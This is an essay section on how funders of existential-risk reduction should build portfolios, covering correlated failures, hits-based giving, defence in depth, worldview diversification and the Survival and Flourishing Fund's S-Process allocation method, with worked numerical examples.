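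When options share a cause of failure, each failure is also evidence that the others will fail. In the right-hand column of the table, five failures in a row would raise the probability that none of the options can work from 50% to about 75%, and lower the sixth option's chance from 10% to about 5%. A funder who pays for all ten at once gives up the chance to stop early. That may still be the right choice if the deadline is close, because ten three-year projects run one after another take thirty years.

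TsviBT, in *All of TsviBT's Comments + Replies*, argues that unusual projects at the edge of a field often offer the largest gains, partly because people learn more from them. He adds that they are harder to judge, since funders know less about the subject and applicants have shorter track records. This also makes it easier for applicants to mislead funders. A small first grant limits what the funder can lose, but the funder will learn very little from it unless the applicant says in advance what would count as failure.

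### Many donors and one portfolio

A portfolio is the set of options that people support together, with the share of resources each option receives. It can be diverse even if each donor follows Landsburg's advice and supports only one option. Suppose ten donors have $10 million each, and the best project can use $40 million before another project becomes better. If all ten choose at the same time without talking to each other, they all fund the best project, and it gets $60 million more than it should. If they choose one after another and can see what earlier donors gave, the first four fund it and the other six fund other projects.

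Donors can therefore get much of the benefit of diversification by telling one another what they plan to do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists organisations that could use more money than Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, had provided. Other donors can start from that list instead of repeating the evaluations.

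Without this kind of coordination, an option that everyone thinks is second best gets no support. TsviBT thinks this happens to many ways of preventing an AI catastrophe. Researchers and funders have to specialise, and they tend to believe their own speciality is particularly important. When they think aloud about where to put their own money or effort, they rule out many alternatives, which makes sense for one person but not for the whole field. He advises capable newcomers to consider starting something neglected before they join an existing effort.

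### Medium chances and long shots

Two options with a 10% chance of success each give a 19% chance of at least one success, and twenty options at 1% give 18%. If both portfolios cost the same and success would be equally valuable, they are almost equally good. The formula alone therefore does not support the view, held by some people, that the ideal portfolio consists of several medium-probability options (about 10% to 50% each) rather than long shots (less than about 10%).

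A better argument is that people estimate medium chances more accurately than small ones. An experienced engineer can often tell a project with a 10% chance of success from one with a 30% chance, but few people can tell 1% from 0.1%. The optimizer's curse also makes the projects a funder picks look better than they are. Suppose two options estimated at 10% really have a 7% chance each, and twenty estimated at 1% really have a 0.3% chance each. The chance of at least one success is then 13.5% for the two options and about 6% for the twenty.

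Another advantage of supporting several projects is that the funder can check its estimates. If it supports ten independent projects with an estimated 30% chance of success each and all of them fail, the estimates were probably too high, because this would happen only 3% of the time if they were correct. If the estimates were 1% instead, the funder would learn almost nothing from ten failures, since correct estimates would lead to that result 90% of the time. It would take about 355 failures in a row to give equally strong evidence that the estimates were too high, and very few funders will ever support that many similar projects.

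But a grant to a project with a medium chance of success may still be unlikely to make a difference. Projects that look likely to succeed tend to attract other funders, so the grant's s may be only 1% even if the project has a 40% chance of success. Many of these projects also remove little risk when they succeed, as biodefence does in the worked example.

Shared causes of failure also matter more for medium-probability options than for low-probability ones. Suppose two options each have a 40% chance of success. If they are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. This falls to 48% if both can succeed only in the same half of possible worlds, and rises to 80% if they never both succeed. For two options at 1%, the chance is between 1.98% and 2% in all three cases. A portfolio of medium-probability options should therefore include ones that would fail for different reasons,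 such as one that helps if AGI comes soon and another that helps if it comes late.

Preferring options with a medium chance of success is a reasonable habit because it corrects for estimates of very small chances, which are usually less reliable, but it shouldn't be a rule. If the estimates are accurate, an option with a 1% chance of success is as good as one with a 10% chance if its success would be worth ten times as much. If the true chances are 0.3% and 7%, as above, the first option's success has to be worth about 23 times as much. That is a demanding standard, but a method that made alignment much easier might meet it.

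TsviBT's preferences as a grant evaluator fall somewhere in between. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), he writes that he is not very interested in projects whose best plausible result is a small gain in brainpower, but he thinks those with a medium chance of a small but real gain could definitely be worth it.

### Hits-based giving

In a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky defended the opposite approach, which he calls hits-based giving. He argues that a few enormous successes may account for most of the good that philanthropy does, so a funder should accept projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value is high enough. His historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the plant research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work that led to the contraceptive pill. In a talk published by Open Philanthropy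 (2017), he compares this approach with venture capital, in which nine investments out of ten might fail completely while the tenth pays for them all.

Venture capitalists know which of their companies succeeded, but a funder trying to prevent a pandemic may never learn whether its grant helped. Karnofsky's historical examples also come from a list of famous successes, and nobody keeps an equally good list of failures. A later post, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study of how often hits-based grants succeed. For existential risk, the study could count only intermediate successes, such as a new field of research or a law that passed.

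Hits-based giving also needs many grants. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that ten independent grants all fail, and it takes 29 to reach a 95% chance of at least one success. This is a practical problem for an organisation that has to keep its donors' confidence through a long series of failures. It matters less for a donor who only wants the world to go well, since other people's grants also serve that goal.

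A funder can combine hits-based giving and a preference for medium chances in one portfolio if it judges both by expected reduction in risk, after correcting the estimates. Karnofsky says hits-based funders will sometimes have to go against conventional wisdom and some experts. Before doing so, they should at least find out why the experts disagree.

### Several points of intervention

Some catastrophes happen only if several things go wrong. TsviBT imagines a disaster that requires five events, each with a 90% chance given that the previous ones happened. The disaster then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵). If people lower the chance of each event to 80%, the disaster's chance falls to 33%. Five efforts that each look unimpressive would together remove almost half the risk.

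He uses this example to argue that people who want to prevent a catastrophe from AGI should look for every plausible place to intervene. These include treaties, philanthropists, students who might become AI researchers, academic opinion and reprogenetics. He encouraged someone who was trying to interest the French government in the problem, although many people in policy think only the United States and China matter. He compares the strategy to basketball players who challenge their opponents all over the court instead of waiting near their own basket. This takes more effort and leaves the basket less protected, but gives them more chances to win back the ball.

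Multiplying the probabilities doesn't by itself favour spreading effort, however. The five efforts lowered the chances by 50 percentage points in total. If people could instead lower the chance of a single event by all 50 points, from 90% to 40%, the chance of disaster would be 26% rather than 33%. The argument for spreading effort depends on TsviBT's further claim that it is often easy to make an event somewhat less likely and hard to make it much less likely. For example, a campaign might persuade one funder to stop paying for dangerous research, but the researchers could still turn to ten others.

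He also warns that the five events may be connected. If campaigners fail to persuade large countries to ban AGI research, they will probably fail to persuade the researchers too, perhaps because the danger doesn't feel real to either group. Making the danger clearer could then help with both. He doesn't recommend trying things at random, since most plans don't help and many do harm. His approach therefore helps with finding options but not much with choosing between them.

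*Defence in depth against human extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection, all of which must fail for humanity to go extinct: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making humanity resilient enough to survive a global one. For an engineered pandemic, checks on DNA orders are part of prevention, early detection and vaccines are part of the response, and protected food and water supplies are part of resilience.

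Suppose, with invented numbers, that prevention has a 20% chance of failing over a century, response has a 10% chance of failing if prevention does, and resilience has a 5% chance of failing if both do. The risk of extinction is then 0.1% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05). Halving any one of the three chances halves the total, even though prevention has to improve by 10 percentage points and resilience by only 2.5. A funder should therefore choose the layer where halving the chance of failure costs least. That layer usually becomes more expensive to improve as people work on it, and eventually another becomes the better choice.

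Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three. They also point to risk factors, which are events or conditions that weaken several layers without themselves threatening extinction. A war between great powers might be one, because it could make laboratories less safe, stop countries from sharing vaccines and disrupt food supplies. Such a war poses the same kind of problem as the shared cause of failure in the table.

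The conclusion fits pandemics better than AI. People can survive an outbreak on an isolated island, but a hostile superintelligence could look for them there. If response and resilience would almost certainly fail against such a system and money could not improve them much, nearly all the money for that scenario should go to prevention. Work on response and resilience can achieve more against weaker AI systems, which people might still be able to detect and shut down.

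### How funders divide their money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, follows an approach that Karnofsky named worldview diversification in 2016. A worldview here is a set of values and beliefs that leads to particular priorities, such as giving great weight to future generations or to animals. The organisation supports several worldviews it finds plausible instead of only the most likely one. It does this partly because extra money does less good as spending on any one worldview grows, and partly because staff who know several fields can move money between them if the organisation changes its mind.

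The approach explains why one foundation pays for AI safety, malaria prevention and campaigns for farm animals. It gives less guidance on existential risk, because extinction would be terrible under most worldviews. AI received 59% of the funding up to 2021 that Cremer and Kemp counted. In 2025 alone, Coefficient spent more than twice as much on AI as it had in total up to 2021.

Rethink Priorities objects to dividing a budget by cause before comparing projects. Returns diminish as each project gets more money, just as they do for each cause, and an allocation based on past averages can go out of date. An excellent biodefence project might get nothing because the funder has already spent its biodefence budget, while a weaker AI project gets a grant because the AI budget has money left. But a funder who compares projects directly still needs people who know each field well enough to judge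 its projects.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a different method. Twelve recommenders evaluated applications and estimated how the value of a grant to each applicant would change as the grant grew. Tallinn made similar estimates of the value of trusting each recommender with money. A computer simulation then distributed the budget in small amounts, sending each one wherever it appeared most valuable, and the donor could adjust the result.

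Suppose a recommender has $600,000 and two applicants. The first dollar to applicant A is worth 10 and the first dollar to B is worth 6, and each value falls steadily to zero at $1 million. A gets the first $400,000, after which another dollar to A is also worth 6. The remaining $200,000 is divided so that the next dollar stays equally valuable for both, which leaves A with $475,000 and B with $125,000. Falling returns alone produce this split, without any rule that the two should share.

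The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender over those that everyone finds acceptable, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2021). A committee that decided by majority vote would rarely choose such projects. In 2025, for example, the process recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a company trying to make human eggs from stem cells, though two of the three groups of recommenders gave it nothing. The drawback is that the most enthusiastic of twelve people is often too optimistic. The 2025 round partly allowed for this by adding a simulated recommender that averaged all the others and accounted for about a tenth of the money.

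The round recommended $34.33 million for 89 organisations, but the funding was concentrated on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about $29.4 million went to AI, $2.6 million to biosecurity, and less than $0.2 million to other global catastrophic risks. It also reports an impression that earlier rounds gave more to reducing nuclear risk and to preparing for catastrophes of any kind. If AI turned out to be much less dangerous than the recommenders believe, most of these grants would lose their value at the same time.

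For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to widen what it supports by adding three rounds, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each has $2 million to $4 million, out of an expected total of $20 million to $40 million. The fund often gives more than it expects. In 2024, for example, it estimated $5 million to $15 million for its main round and gave $19.86 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page.

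The enhancement round closed to applications in July, and the fund expected to announce the recommendations by the end of November. TsviBT, one of the round's recommenders, says he will favour work on reprogenetics but will also consider studies of how a brain interface could amplify intelligence. His ideal applicant would describe a technology that could produce very large gains, set out the steps to build it, and propose to remove one of the main obstacles. The round's budget is at most 2% of the $200 million to $1 billion he thinks reprogenetics needs. That budget can pay for early experiments and studies but not for the whole technology, and it is a sensible size for a first trial of an option whose value is so uncertain.

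In *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, Liron Shapira (2026), one of the recommenders for the fund's 2026 main round, describes its approach more loosely as "throw everything at the problem". The projects he describes range from off switches for AI systems to moral principles that might lead an uncontrollable AI to treat people well. If the recommenders still reject weak applications, this is much like looking for every point of intervention, but taken literally, it would be a poor way to spend a limited budget.

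William MacAskill argued in 2025 that effective altruists, who try to find the best ways of doing good, should work on more of the problems that advanced AI will create. In addition to work on preventing AI takeover, he wants more attention to the character of AI systems, the welfare of digital minds, and the danger that a small group will use AI to seize power. Few people work on these problems, so early work may be unusually productive. But some of these problems affect how good the future will be more than whether humanity survives, which makes them hard to compare with biodefence.

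### When spreading only avoids a decision

An undecided funder who gives something to every option gives up little risk reduction if the options are nearly tied. In the worked example, splitting $100 million between enhancement and AI safety research would reduce risk by 5.2 basis points if returns were constant, only 0.3 less than putting it all into the best option. The loss is much larger when one option is clearly better, or when the shares are too small for any project to succeed.

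Equal shares are a warning sign, because even with diminishing returns, giving the same amount to each option is rarely best when the options differ. Equal shares also depend on how the funder groups the options. A funder who gives a third each to AI, biodefence and enhancement might later split AI into research and governance and give a quarter to each of the four. AI's share would rise from a third to a half without any new information about AI.

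A budget cut is another useful test. If the recommender with two applicants had $400,000 instead of $600,000, A should get all of it. A funder who instead reduces every grant by a third is probably protecting relationships or avoiding an argument. Committees are especially prone to this because members can trade support for their favourite projects.

It also helps to ask what evidence would move money from one option to another. A funder might decide, for example, to stop funding enhancement if no laboratory has made a usable human egg from a stem cell by 2030. A funder who can't name any such result is not learning from the portfolio, however many projects it includes. The hardest question is whether the last $1 million given to the weakest grant does as much good as another $1 million would do for the strongest.
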